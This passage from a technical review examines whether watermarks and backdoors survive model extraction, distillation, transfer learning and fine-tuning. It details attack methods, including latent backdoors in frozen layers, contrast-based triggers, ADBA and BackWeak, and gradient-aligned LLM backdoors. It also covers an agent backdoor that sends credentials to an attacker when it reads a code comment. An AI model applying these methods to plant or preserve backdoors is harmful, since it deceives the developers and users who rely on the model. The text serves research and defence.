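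Ordinary watermarks still fail to survive model extraction. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) tested watermarks made from images unlike the training data, both in conventional neural networks and in hyperdimensional classifiers, which compare very long vectors. Every extracted copy was accurate, but none reproduced the planted answers more often than chance. Several newer watermarks therefore use triggers made entirely from images like those the model already handles.

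Lv and colleagues make watermark images by combining two classes. For example, they might paste part of a car photograph onto an airplane photograph in a particular way and label the result "bird". One term in the training loss teaches the model the planted label. A second term keeps the model's output on the composite image close to its outputs on both cars and airplanes, so that the output is not unusual for the task. With the label term alone, 80.80% of composites got the planted label in the teacher but only 26.95% did in the copy. With both terms, the rates were 100% in the teacher and 76.20% in the copy.

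The watermark should respond to only one way of combining cars and airplanes, so Lv and colleagues also trained the teacher to label other mixtures as either a car or an airplane. With this training, the copy called 5.26% of the other mixtures birds, compared with 48.10% without it. The copy therefore inherited this distinction as well as the planted label, even though the thief sent the teacher no composite images.

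Across several extraction attacks on supervised models, copies gave the planted label 82.84% of the time on average. When the teacher and copy had different architectures, the average was 64.04%, still well above the 30% that Lv and colleagues require before alleging theft. But the watermark does not survive if the attacker sees only the model's top label for each query. Watermarking can also lower accuracy, which fell from 93.55% to 85.93% on CIFAR-10 in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

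In *DeepTracer*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make collages from four classes, chosen to cover as much as possible of what the model has learned. They add a loss that draws the collages toward the target class and away from the others. On Fashion-MNIST, this lowered accuracy by 0.06 points compared with a model with no watermark, while EWE lowered it by 5.17 points. They also make a trial copy and keep only the collages that work on both the teacher and the trial copy but not on a clean model. This selection makes ownership easier to prove, but success on the selected collages is weaker evidence of how much of the watermark a copy inherits.

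Kim and colleagues use ordinary training images with deliberately wrong labels and no added pattern. When they simply trained a teacher to memorize 100 such images, its copy got none of the planted labels. They then trained the teacher to give the planted label to every slightly altered version of each image too, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_b)+\frac{\lambda}{|D_q|}\sum_{(x,y')\in D_q}\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(h_\theta(x+\delta),y'\big)$$

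where $\mathcal{L}(\theta;D_b)$ is the loss on ordinary data, $D_q$ contains the mislabeled images, $h_\theta$ is the teacher and $\lambda$ sets the watermark's weight. The maximum finds the small change $\delta$ that most weakens the planted answer $y'$, and training then corrects for it. The planted label thus covers a region around each image, which a copy is more likely to reproduce than a single point. Copies gave 82.00% of the planted labels when trained on full probabilities and 51.33% when trained on top labels. But the teacher's accuracy was 87.81%, about five points below that of the teacher that just memorized the images.

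Xiao and colleagues used the same method, but their copies gave the planted labels no more often than chance on CIFAR-10 and never on ImageNette. They used only 10 watermark images, and their teacher was only 73.77% accurate, partly because the method worked poorly with the usual practice of training on altered images. Their thief also used different queries. Kim and colleagues' thief used the teacher's own training inputs, and their higher figure may depend on that.

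### Does more entanglement mean more inheritance?

Xiao and colleagues measure entanglement directly. At each layer, they average the representations of the watermarked inputs and, separately, those of the ordinary inputs, then compute the absolute cosine similarity between the two averages. The model's entanglement score is the lowest value across the layers. It is 1 if the two averages point in the same or opposite directions at every layer, and 0 if they are at right angles at any layer. Across EWE, Lv and colleagues' watermark and several backdoors, higher scores were associated with higher watermark success in the copied model. For the backdoors, success fell sharply at scores below about 0.3.

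Their own watermark uses no added pattern. It takes images from several classes outside the model's task and gives them all one label. They trained CIFAR-10 teachers with different additions to the loss:

| Addition to the loss | Entanglement score | Watermark success in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 57.33% |
| SNNL, as in EWE | 0.85 | 73.33% |
| Direct increase in similarity | 0.92 | 92.00% |
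| Keeping watermarked inputs clustered | 0.04 | 68.67% |
| Similarity and clustering together | 0.75 | 91.33% |

Raising the score directly helped a lot and reduced accuracy less than the SNNL did. But the score cannot fully explain the result, because the teacher with a score of 0.04 passed on more of its watermark than the one with 0.19. Xiao and colleagues argue that extraction fails when the two representations are at right angles at any layer, and a score of 0.04 means they are very close to right angles.

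The thief's queries may explain why, because they included many images from outside the task, though none from the classes used for the watermark. A teacher that has learned to give one label to varied outside images may also give it to some of these queries, which would teach the copy part of the watermark directly. This resembles the effect Hong and colleagues found with artificial images.

### Rehearsing the theft

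The watermark in the two-input network used a shared neuron but still disappeared, because it did not change the answers that the copier saw. An owner could therefore skip entanglement and instead optimize what the copy learns. *T2S* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by training a simulated stolen model alongside the teacher.

The simulated copy, with parameters $\theta_S$, takes a small step toward matching the teacher's probabilities on ordinary images. The next step is to measure its loss on the watermarked images, $\mathcal{L}_{WM}$, and work out how a change in the teacher's parameters $\theta_T$ would have affected that loss:

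$$\nabla_{\theta_T}\mathcal{L}_{WM}=\Big(\frac{\partial\theta_S}{\partial\theta_T}\Big)^{\top}\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_{WM}$$

The gradient on the right, $\nabla_{\theta_S}\mathcal{L}_{WM}$, shows how the copy must change to give the planted answers more often. The factor in parentheses shows how the teacher's parameters affect the copy through the teacher's answers on ordinary images. Training then adjusts the teacher so that these answers make the copy more likely to give the planted ones, while a separate term preserves the teacher's accuracy.

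On CIFAR-10, watermark success in a separately trained copy rose sharply after one pass through the data, while accuracy dipped slightly and then recovered. The method needs a teacher that already works, since a teacher and simulated copy trained from scratch reached only 36.47% accuracy and 23.00% watermark success. The simulated copy uses the teacher's architecture and training data, but Mei and colleagues report that the watermark also resists a range of other extraction attacks.

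An earlier method changed the trigger images instead of the teacher. This risks producing images that fool any classifier, so its designers had to check them against clean models throughout. Mei and colleagues avoid that risk by keeping the trigger images fixed.

*Neural Honeytrace* (2025) adds the watermark without retraining the model. The system compares each query's features with those of the watermark, and the more similar they are, the further it shifts the answer toward the planted one. For customers who see only labels, it occasionally changes the label, with a probability that depends on the similarity. This spreads the watermark thinly over many ordinary answers, so the data the thief trains on contains it even if no query contains the trigger.

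### Text watermarks are not rare behaviors

Student models distilled from language models readily inherit a different type of watermark, the statistical text watermark. It uses a secret key and the last few tokens to assign a pseudorandom score to every possible next token, then makes high-scoring tokens slightly more likely. Readers don't notice the change, but anyone with the key can add up the scores over a long text and see that the total is too high to be due to chance.

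*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) showed that a model fine-tuned on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. In *TextSeal* (2026), students trained on a teacher's step-by-step reasoning inherited its watermark under all three schemes tested. The students also got much better at school mathematics problems, whether or not their training text was watermarked. *Watermark Basins* (2026) compared 100 students of watermarked teachers with one student of an unwatermarked teacher and again found no loss in accuracy.

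*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below $10^{-30}$ for detecting a watermark in a student model, even when the test prompts were not in the student's training data. A weak effect can produce p-values this small if enough tokens are tested. Suppose the key favors half of all tokens, and a student picks favored tokens 52% of the time instead of 50%. Over 100,000 independent tokens, the standard deviation of that share is about 0.16 percentage points, so a difference of 2 points is more than 12 standard deviations and has a p-value of around $10^{-36}$.

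A text watermark has no trigger and slightly changes nearly every sentence a model writes, whereas a backdoor has a large effect on a few inputs. When a student is trained on the teacher's text, the watermark is present throughout the training data, so its transfer is not evidence that a rare behavior would also transfer. Finding the watermark in a student proves that the student was trained on the teacher's text, but not that its developer stole the text, because the developer could have used text that the teacher's customers had posted online.

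Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a stand-in for the student to choose the tokens that will make the mark easiest to detect after fine-tuning, much as Mei and colleagues use a simulated copy. They report stronger detection with little loss of quality, even when they don't know the student's architecture. A student can also pick up a mark without seeing the teacher's text. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), students that learned only from a model's numerical scores of their answers still acquired a mark, which appeared in how they formatted their answers and which solution strategies they chose.

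## How do latent backdoors pass through transfer learning?

A latent backdoor pulls triggered inputs toward a class that the model doesn't recognize yet, and it has no effect until somebody adds that class. This differs from entangled watermarks, which pull marked inputs toward an existing class.

Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, designed the latent backdoor to get around a problem transfer learning poses for attackers. A company that wants to recognize its employees' faces might download a model trained on celebrities, keep most of its layers and train a new final layer on photographs of the employees. Replacing the final layer removes any link between a trigger and a label. The attacker couldn't have linked a trigger to an employee's name anyway, because the celebrity model had no such label. Yao and colleagues call the downloaded model the teacher and the adapted one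 the student, although the student is not trained on the teacher's outputs.

Their attack links the trigger to the target person's representation at an inner layer, which exists whether or not the model has a label for that person. The attacker needs one or more photographs of the target and a general set of other faces. The first step is to retrain the teacher with a temporary final layer that includes the target. The attacker then reserves a small square in the corner of the image for the trigger and searches for the best pattern $\Delta$ to put there:

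$$\Delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{x}\sum_{x_t}D\big(F_k(x\oplus\Delta),\,F_k(x_t)\big)$$

Here $F_k(x)$ is the teacher's representation of image $x$ at layer $k$, and $D$ is the mean squared difference. The first sum runs over all the attacker's images and the second over the photographs $x_t$ of the target. The search finds the pattern that brings every face's representation as close as possible to the target's.

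So far only the trigger has changed. The attacker next adjusts the teacher's weights to bring the representations closer still, using this loss for each image $x$ with label $y$:

$$J=\ell\big(y,F(x)\big)+\lambda\,D\big(F_k(x\oplus\Delta^{*}),\,\phi\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. In the second, $\phi$ is the average representation of the target's photographs, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly training pulls the representations of triggered images toward that average. After training, the attacker restores the original final layer, so the published teacher classifies celebrities as before and has no output for the target.

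### The argument from frozen layers

Suppose the company freezes the first $k$ layers, which means that training leaves their weights unchanged. Let $g$ be those layers and $h$ whatever the company trains on top, so that the student computes $h(g(x))$. The attacker has made $g(x\oplus\Delta^{*})$ nearly equal to $g(x_t)$, which gives

$$h\big(g(x\oplus\Delta^{*})\big)\approx h\big(g(x_t)\big)$$

for almost any $h$. The company trains $h$ to give the target's name when it receives $g(x_t)$, so $h$ should give the same name when the trigger is present. In effect, the company finishes building the backdoor with clean photographs of its own employee.

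The argument assumes that the student includes the target class and that its developer freezes the first $k$ layers. The attacker can encourage this by recommending which layers to freeze, as model publishers often do. At the time, tutorials from Google and Facebook advised training only the last layer. The attacker's photographs of the target must also produce representations similar to those of the student's own photographs.

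The argument also assumes that a small mismatch at layer $k$ stays small. Later layers can magnify it, especially if they have to distinguish the target from someone who looks similar. Yao and colleagues say that the backdoor becomes active "with a high probability", but their proof doesn't bound this magnification, so the claim rests on their experiments.

### Digits, signs, faces and irises

Yao and colleagues tested latent backdoors on four tasks. They adapted a teacher that recognized the digits 0 to 4 into a student for 5 to 9, and a teacher for German traffic signs into a student for American signs. They also adapted a celebrity-face model into two students, one for recognizing 65 other public figures and one for identifying people by their irises. They trained only the last one or two layers of each student. The attacker had 45 to 50 images of the target in the first three tasks and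 three in the iris task.

| Task | Student's ASR, several target images | Student's average ASR, one target image | Clean accuracy, infected teacher | Clean accuracy, clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

The accuracy columns are for the attack with several images. Yao and colleagues call the students of infected and clean teachers comparable, which is fair for three of the tasks. On faces, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.8%, which more than tripled the error rate. When the backdoor was planted one layer later, accuracy fell only to 94.0%. A developer who had never trained a student from the clean teacher might not notice either drop.

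The 46.6% rate on digits overstates the backdoor's effect, because a student with no backdoor would give a randomly chosen target label about 20% of the time. The triggered images showed digits from 0 to 4, but the student could only answer 5 to 9, which left it five possible answers. This baseline hardly matters for the rates near 100%. Yao and colleagues got matching results when they put triggers on images from the student's own test set.

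The attack also worked when the target images came from a different source than the student's data. Smartphone pictures of a stop sign gave an attack success rate of 100% on a student trained with a standard set of American signs. For irises, images of the target's eyes cropped from online photographs gave 90.8% on a student trained with volunteers' phone pictures.

The choice of pattern was essential. When Yao and colleagues planted 100 random patterns in the traffic-sign teacher, the students' ASR stayed below 20%. The optimized pattern may therefore work mostly as a universal adversarial perturbation, without the backdoor. Testing it on students of the clean teacher would settle this, but the published results include only those students' accuracy. The face task provides some indirect evidence. The backdoor was at layer 14 of 16, and retraining any earlier layer cut the ASR to 0%. This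 follows from the freezing argument, but a perturbation fitted to one set of weights might also fail once those weights change.

### Inheriting weights and inheriting a function

The student has a working backdoor even though the trigger never appears in its training data. The backdoor survives because the trigger produces the representation that identifies the target, and the student needs that representation to tell the target from other people, as its ordinary job requires. This is a clear case of entanglement helping a backdoor to survive.

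It says much less about distillation. Let $f$ be the whole model, and let the subscripts $T$ and $S$ stand for teacher and student. The two kinds of copying then guarantee different things:

$$\text{Transfer learning with frozen layers:}\quad g_S(x)=g_T(x)\ \text{ for every } x$$

$$\text{Successful distillation:}\quad f_S(x)\approx f_T(x)\ \text{ for } x \text{ like the fitting data}$$

Transfer learning copies all of $g$, including the teacher's response to triggered images, even though the student's developer never uses such an image. Distillation on clean faces wouldn't force the student to respond to the trigger, just as copying the two-input network didn't preserve its watermark. Distilling the infected face teacher is even less likely to transfer the backdoor, because that teacher has no output for the target person and its other outputs could contain at most an indirect trace of them.

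The two kinds of copying differ greatly in practice. In *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) planted four standard backdoors in ImageNet classifiers and distilled the classifiers on clean photographs. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from at least 96% in the teachers to below 1% in the students. A backdoor built from patterns already common in clean photographs kept an ASR of about 95% or more. Distillation can therefore pass on a backdoor, but only if the data used to train the student exposes it.

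Feature distillation, which De Muri and colleagues list as a third form of distillation for language models, falls in between. It trains the student to match the teacher's internal representations as well as its outputs, which could transmit more of $g$, but still only on the fitting data.

### Frozen layers in newer models

Developers still freeze layers often enough for the original attack to matter. According to *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025), developers of image classifiers usually freeze the pretrained encoder, which turns an image into features, or adjust it only slightly. For vision-language models, which answer questions about images, developers typically train only a small adapter between the image encoder and the language model (*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, 2026). Liu and Zhang showed in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised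 Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) that compromising the encoder alone can make these models describe things that aren't in the picture.

The matching loss is also still in use. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), it makes triggered images produce nearly the same representation as images of the target class, and the attacker uses pictures from the internet instead of the user's real ones.

Some parts of a model may barely change even when developers retrain all of it. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Fine-tuning changed the vision and language parts 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements, so they planted a backdoor only in the stable parts, with an everyday object as the trigger. ASR here reflects how badly the trigger disrupts the robot's task.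 After users' clean fine-tuning on a set of simulated tasks, the average ASR was 95.3%, compared with 31.7% for an earlier attack on such models. In one group of tasks, the robot succeeded 95.6% of the time without the object in view and 2.0% of the time with it.

### Fine-tuning the whole encoder

If every layer changes substantially, the freezing argument no longer applies. In *Poison-then-Hide*, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) retested the latent backdoor by fine-tuning a whole image encoder on aerial photographs in 45 classes. Its attack success rate (ASR) was 2.3%, about the same as guessing. On tissue slides with two classes, its ASR was 57%, but most of that came from images the model already assigned to the target label without the trigger. Adding the trigger changed the answer to the target label for only 1.9% of images from the other class.

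Their own attack trains the encoder on the backdoor and the user's likely task together, using data the attacker has collected. Further training then suppresses the backdoor, which returns when the user fine-tunes the model. With the aerial photographs, ASR was 99.5% after the backdoor was planted, close to zero at release and 87% after full fine-tuning on clean images.

To find out why the backdoor survived, Jin and colleagues saved versions of the encoder with similar backdoors that had learned the ordinary task to different degrees. Versions with higher accuracy on the task tended to keep a higher ASR after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54. They infer that learning the task and the backdoor together puts both in the same features, where fine-tuning is less likely to erase the backdoor. But the correlation could also arise because an encoder that already performs the user's task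 needs less retraining, which would protect a backdoor even if it used separate features.

Learning the task alone was also not enough. An older attack produced an encoder with 68% accuracy on the same task, but its attack success rate after fine-tuning was only 12%. The new attack also depends on the user's data resembling the attacker's. When the attacker prepared for photographs of house numbers and the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, the trigger changed 0.04% of answers to the target, even though the labels were the same ten digits and the student was over 99% accurate. When the user's images were also house numbers, the trigger changed 45%.

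How well a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on the type of network. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), fine-tuning the final layers on about 500 clean images left one backdoor's attack success rate above 99% in two kinds of network but cut it from 93.5% to 40.3% in a ResNet.

### Fine-tuning language models

Work on language models explains survival in terms of gradients. Let $L_b$ be the backdoor's loss, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the planted behavior, and let $G_b$ be its gradient. If $G_c$ is the gradient of the user's clean training loss and $\eta$ the size of a training step, then one small step changes the backdoor's loss to approximately

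$$L_b(\theta-\eta G_c)\ \approx\ L_b(\theta)-\eta\,G_b^{\top}G_c$$

Ordinary training strengthens the backdoor when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, making their product positive, and weakens it when they point in opposite directions.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) chose trigger words that align the gradients. In a small Llama model, clean fine-tuning on the same task cut the ASR of an ordinary rare-word trigger from 87% to 4%, while the aligned trigger stayed at 100%. Across three small models, the aligned trigger kept an ASR of at least 99% after further training on mathematics and programming. But that training included clean examples of the original task. Without them, ASR in one model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the original task also fell.

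The formula covers only one step, and its predictions can fail over many steps. In one of these models, an ordinary trigger's ASR dropped from 100% to 70% even though its cosine similarity with the clean task was positive, at 0.20. Cui and colleagues also measured the gradients with respect to the last layer's representations rather than the weights, so their similarity score is only a proxy for the product in the formula.

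Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied programming agents that send a file of credentials to an attacker after reading a certain comment in code. Fine-tuning on successful examples of ordinary work reduced ASR from 100% to between 7% and 20% in three models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for solving tasks, then changed these rates by no more than one percentage point. Zhan and colleagues note that Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Malice in Agentland*. In one test with a different placement of the trigger, ASR rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but the test used 100 triggered inputs, so the rise could be chance.

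Before releasing the model, an attacker can train it further to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of ordinary training. This raised the attack success rate after both stages from 20% to 76% in the 7-billion-parameter model and from 8% to 36% in the largest. However, planting the original backdoor had already reduced the number of problems the largest model solved from 101 to 20 out of 300, which a developer would probably notice.

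*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that continued pretraining on clean text also weakens backdoors slowly, at a rate that depends on how the attacker mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. These findings all concern a backdoor that is already in the weights, so aligned gradients in a teacher don't guarantee that a student distilled into a fresh network will acquire it.

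Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, removed the input trigger and made fine-tuning activate the planted behavior. One of their Llama models complied with 3.1% of harmful requests at release and 94.7% after fine-tuning on mathematics. An uncompromised model complied with 24.2% after the same fine-tuning. They count distillation as a kind of fine-tuning that can activate the behavior. In that case the compromised model is the student, which learns from another model's outputs but starts with the attacker's weights.

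## How do image-classifier backdoors survive distillation?

A student doesn't share its teacher's weights, so an attacker who publishes a backdoored classifier has to make the backdoor affect the outputs that the student copies. Since 2021, researchers have reported attack success rates (ASRs) above 90% in students. But some of their triggers work just as well on students whose teachers had no backdoor.

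### Simulating the student

Ge, Wang and colleagues' *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) introduced the Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attack (ADBA), the first attack designed to pass from a teacher to its student. The attacker trains the teacher alongside a "shadow" model that imitates it, as a real student would, and uses the shadow to make the teacher's backdoor transfer to students. ADBA also optimizes the trigger, searching for a pattern that makes models give the target label to any image containing it, with a penalty for large patterns. Mei and colleagues' watermark also relies on a simulated copy but keeps its trigger images fixed.

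According to Wang and Zhao, these attacks often assume that the attacker and the user train on the same dataset, which makes the attacker's simulated distillation closer to the user's than it would be in practice.

Ge and colleagues tested students with several architectures. On average, the students gave the target label to 95.92% of triggered images on MNIST's handwritten digits, 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 90.19% on German road signs. When the researchers varied how the user distilled the teacher, the averages stayed above 91% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The attack converged after 50 to 70 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and the road signs, where ordinary training takes almost 200.

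These rates are far higher than the few percent typical of ordinary backdoors after distillation, but the same trigger might also work on students distilled from a clean teacher.

### Triggers that are already in the photographs

*INK* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a trigger that occurs naturally in the user's data. It considers a developer who trains a teacher on a large dataset from untrusted sources, then distills it on a smaller, untampered dataset. The attacker can alter a small part of the large dataset but cannot control how the developer trains either model. This attacker is weaker than ADBA's, who trains the teacher.

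The trigger is an unusually high variance in brightness, which in practice means strong contrast. For an image with $n$ pixels, where $g_j$ is the gray level of pixel $j$ and $\bar g$ is the average gray level, the variance is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(g_j-\bar g)^2$$

Two images can have the same average brightness but very different variances. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a low-contrast image of four pixels with gray levels 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 has a variance of about 0.007. An image with two black and two white pixels has a variance of about 0.33, fifty times as high.

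In the main version of the attack, the attacker changes the labels of the 1% of training images with the highest variance to the target label. The teacher learns to associate high variance with that label. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker increases an image's contrast until its variance passes the threshold. A second version alters some of the training images but leaves every label correct.

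The backdoor passes to the student because some of the trusted photographs already have enough contrast to trigger it, so nobody has to add a trigger to the fitting data. If 1% of 50,000 trusted photographs exceed the threshold, the teacher will give the target label to most of those 500, and the student will learn from these wrong labels. Liu and colleagues call such a teacher a "poisoned labeler".

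They distilled their teachers into students that had the same architecture, a different architecture, a different dataset or a slightly different task. On CIFAR-10, the main version's attack success rate (ASR) was at least 99% in all four students, and the version with correct labels reached 94% to 99%. On road signs, where they ran three of the four tests, the two versions' ASRs ranged from 85% to 100%. Four older attacks had ASRs of 79% to 99% in the teachers, but none exceeded 4% in a student.

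The attack comes with a proof that different datasets have nearly the same distribution of variance, but the proof assumes that the pixels of an image are independent random draws. If they were, almost all small images would have variances within about 10% of each other. Real photographs differ much more than that. For example, a photograph of a foggy sky has much less contrast than one of a zebra. The conclusion is still plausible because any large collection of photographs includes some with strong contrast. Lee and colleagues' later backdoor, also built from patterns common in clean photographs, survived distillation just as well.

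A natural trigger has a drawback for the attacker, because ordinary high-contrast photographs will probably also activate the backdoor. A user who looked closely at the images the teacher misclassified might notice that it gave them the same wrong label.

### Fine-tuning a clean teacher gently

In BackWeak, Wang and Zhao's own attack, the attacker first trains a normal teacher, then fine-tunes it in very small steps on a mixture of clean images and triggered images labeled as the target class. The final layer stays fixed, so the network has to connect the trigger to the target class through its features. BackWeak uses neither a simulated student nor a trigger chosen to occur in the user's data.

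Wang and Zhao think that large update steps produce an isolated response to the trigger, while small ones tie that response to the ordinary task. Their experiment with different learning rates supports this: larger steps left the teacher's backdoor intact but largely stopped it from passing to the student.

The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image. The search for this pattern raises the probability that the clean teacher assigns to the target class, but only while the pattern makes the teacher misclassify less than about 5% of images. Above that limit, the search only tries to reduce those errors. The final pattern raises the target class's probability but usually doesn't change the teacher's prediction.

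Wang and Zhao gave the attacker and the user separate halves of each dataset, so the attacker never saw the user's images. They distilled each teacher into three small networks, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and DenseNet. They used logit distillation, feature distillation, and a third method that trained the student to reproduce relationships among the teacher's outputs.

With three kinds of teacher, this gave 27 students on CIFAR-10. The ASR was at least 89% in 23 of them and between 53% and 66% in the other four, which were all ShuffleNets. This unevenness matters because an attacker can't choose the student's architecture, although even the worst result is far above what ordinary backdoors achieve. On ImageNet-50, a set of larger photographs in 50 classes, the ASR was 70% to 81% after logit distillation and 79% to 99% after the other two methods. On both datasets, the main teacher's students were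 at most about 2.5 points less accurate than students of a clean teacher.

Two further experiments suggest that the teacher's full probabilities carry the backdoor. One varied $\alpha$, the weight the student's loss gives to those probabilities rather than to the true labels. A MobileNet student's ASR rose from 18.51% at $\alpha=0.1$ to 86.14% at $\alpha=0.3$ and 99.49% at $\alpha=0.9$. Training on true labels also weakened EWE in Kim and colleagues' tests.

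Temperature had a similar effect. When the student matched the teacher's probabilities without flattening ($\tau=1$), its ASR was 21.09%, but at $\tau=3$ it was 96.00%. This is consistent with the teacher's small probabilities carrying the backdoor, since a higher temperature increases them.

### When the trigger works on any model

The main objection to ADBA is that its trigger may be a universal adversarial perturbation. ADBA optimizes the trigger to make models give any image the target label, which is also how someone would find a targeted universal perturbation. Such perturbations often work on networks other than the one used to find them. If the trigger is one, distilling from a clean teacher wouldn't protect the user, and the attacker wouldn't need to publish a teacher.

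To check for this, Wang and Zhao applied the triggers to clean teachers and to students distilled from them. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with a ResNet-34 teacher and logit distillation. Each entry is the share of triggered images from other classes to which the model assigned the target label.

| Model | ADBA trigger, no backdoor | ADBA trigger, backdoored teacher | BackWeak trigger, no backdoor | BackWeak trigger, backdoored teacher |
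|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 94.41% | 97.64% | 4.89% | 99.97% |
| MobileNet student | 95.64% | 91.62% | 3.73% | 97.50% |
| ShuffleNet student | 95.33% | 94.27% | 3.40% | 93.07% |
| DenseNet student | 96.40% | 95.63% | 3.63% | 99.21% |

ADBA's trigger worked even in models without a backdoor. Including the other two distillation methods, it worked on 94% to 97% of images in eight of the ten clean models, and on 85% and 90% in the remaining two. BackWeak's trigger worked on only 3% to 5% of images in clean models, so its high attack success rate in students must come from the teacher.

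Wang and Zhao also measured the trigger's target gain, which is how much it increases the share of all images that get the target label. Their definition of a weak trigger limits this gain on clean models.

In all nine CIFAR-10 students, ADBA's trigger had a smaller target gain when the teacher was backdoored than when it was clean. With logit distillation, for example, the gain was 71 to 74 points for the backdoored teacher's students and 86 to 87 for the clean teacher's. The backdoored teacher's students gave the target label to more clean images, which left fewer images for the trigger to change. They were also 9 to 17 points less accurate than the clean teacher's students.

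Some of the backdoor may still have passed from ADBA's teacher to the student. If a trigger already fools a model without a backdoor on 95% of images, adding a backdoor can raise that rate by at most five percentage points. A larger increase is possible with a weaker version of the trigger, and Wang and Zhao made several by increasing the penalty on its size.

| Target gain on the clean teacher (points) | Backdoored teacher's ASR | Students' ASR, three distillation methods |
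|---|---|---|
| 85.06 | 97.64% | 90% to 93% |
| 71.38 | 93.08% | 86% to 88% |
| 55.28 | 90.77% | 76% to 83% |
| 0.00 | 8.09% | 7% to 19% |

They conclude that ADBA depends on its trigger's adversarial strength, because the students' ASR falls as the trigger weakens. But in the last row the teacher barely had a backdoor either, so its students had little to inherit. In the third row, a gain of 55.28 points on CIFAR-10 corresponds to an ASR of about 61% in the clean teacher, and the backdoored teacher's students reached 76% to 83%. The students may have inherited some of that difference, but it could also come from giving the target label too often in general. The published results don't include clean students for comparison.

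BackWeak also depends partly on adversarial strength. On ImageNet-50, Wang and Zhao relaxed the limits on its trigger, which raised the target gain on the clean teacher from 6.72 to 21.26 points. The ASR in a student trained by logit distillation rose much more, from 42.80% to 88.77%. A backdoor seems easier to pass on when its trigger pattern already pushes images slightly toward the target class, though that push is too weak to explain the result by itself.

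INK needs the same check, but its main results don't report how often the contrast trigger works on clean models. Raising the contrast could cause mistakes, but they would be unlikely to fall almost entirely into the attacker's chosen class, since nobody optimized the contrast change to produce that class. The objection is therefore less worrying for INK than for ADBA, but testing the trigger on a student distilled from a clean teacher would settle it.

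### Larger photographs

The ImageNet-50 results seem to support ADBA. Its trigger alone worked on only about 1% of images in clean models but on 54% to 62% in students after logit distillation, an increase that a universal perturbation can't explain.

| Model | ASR, no backdoor | ASR, backdoored teacher | Target gain, backdoored teacher (points) | Accuracy, no backdoor | Accuracy, backdoored teacher |
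|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.18% | 90.09% | 17.63 | 74.09% | 27.34% |
| MobileNet student | 0.77% | 62.02% | 17.77 | 76.29% | 51.99% |
| ShuffleNet student | 1.09% | 53.77% | 13.41 | 76.59% | 54.43% |
| DenseNet student | 1.07% | 59.98% | 16.45 | 75.16% | 51.67% |

These students clearly picked up a bias toward the target label from the teacher, but most of it appeared even without the trigger and so wasn't a backdoor. The trigger raised the share of images given the target label by only 13 to 18 percentage points. Subtracting that gain from the rate on triggered images implies that the students already gave the target label to between 41% and 45% of clean photographs, whereas the correct share, with 50 equally common classes, is 2%.

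The 13 to 18 points that remain look like an inherited backdoor, since the trigger added less than half a point in students of the clean teacher. But the backdoor reduced the teacher's accuracy on clean photographs to 27%, so only a very careless user would distill that teacher.

Feature distillation gave an even more misleading result. The students' ASR was 93% to 96%, but their accuracy was 14% to 20% and the trigger added only 9 to 11 points.

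ADBA may not have to be this destructive. Its original code was not public, so Wang and Zhao wrote their own version and limited the trigger's values to 1/31 of the brightness range. That is about as strict as the limit on BackWeak's trigger, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the tightest limit Ge and colleagues had tested was 1/10. A fainter trigger is harder for the teacher to recognize, and forcing the teacher to respond to it may have ruined its accuracy on the larger photographs.

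On CIFAR-10, the tight limit strengthens the objection. The trigger fooled clean models about 95% of the time even when it was fainter than in the original experiments, and a more visible trigger would probably fool them at least as often.

Another version of ADBA reduced the teacher's accuracy much less. In *Taught Well Learned Ill*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained ADBA teachers and then fine-tuned them to hide the backdoor. Their teacher's accuracy on a different set of 50 ImageNet classes was 61.56%, compared with 70.08% for a clean teacher. The fine-tuning might have restored some of the lost accuracy, but the result suggests that Wang and Zhao's settings contributed to the collapse. The ASR in students of the hidden version was 13% to 45%.

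### A teacher that resists its own trigger

Chen and colleagues hid ADBA's backdoor as a baseline for their own attack. Their attack's trigger is supposed to have no effect on the teacher but work on its students, so a user who tests the teacher for backdoors would find nothing and assume that distillation is safe.

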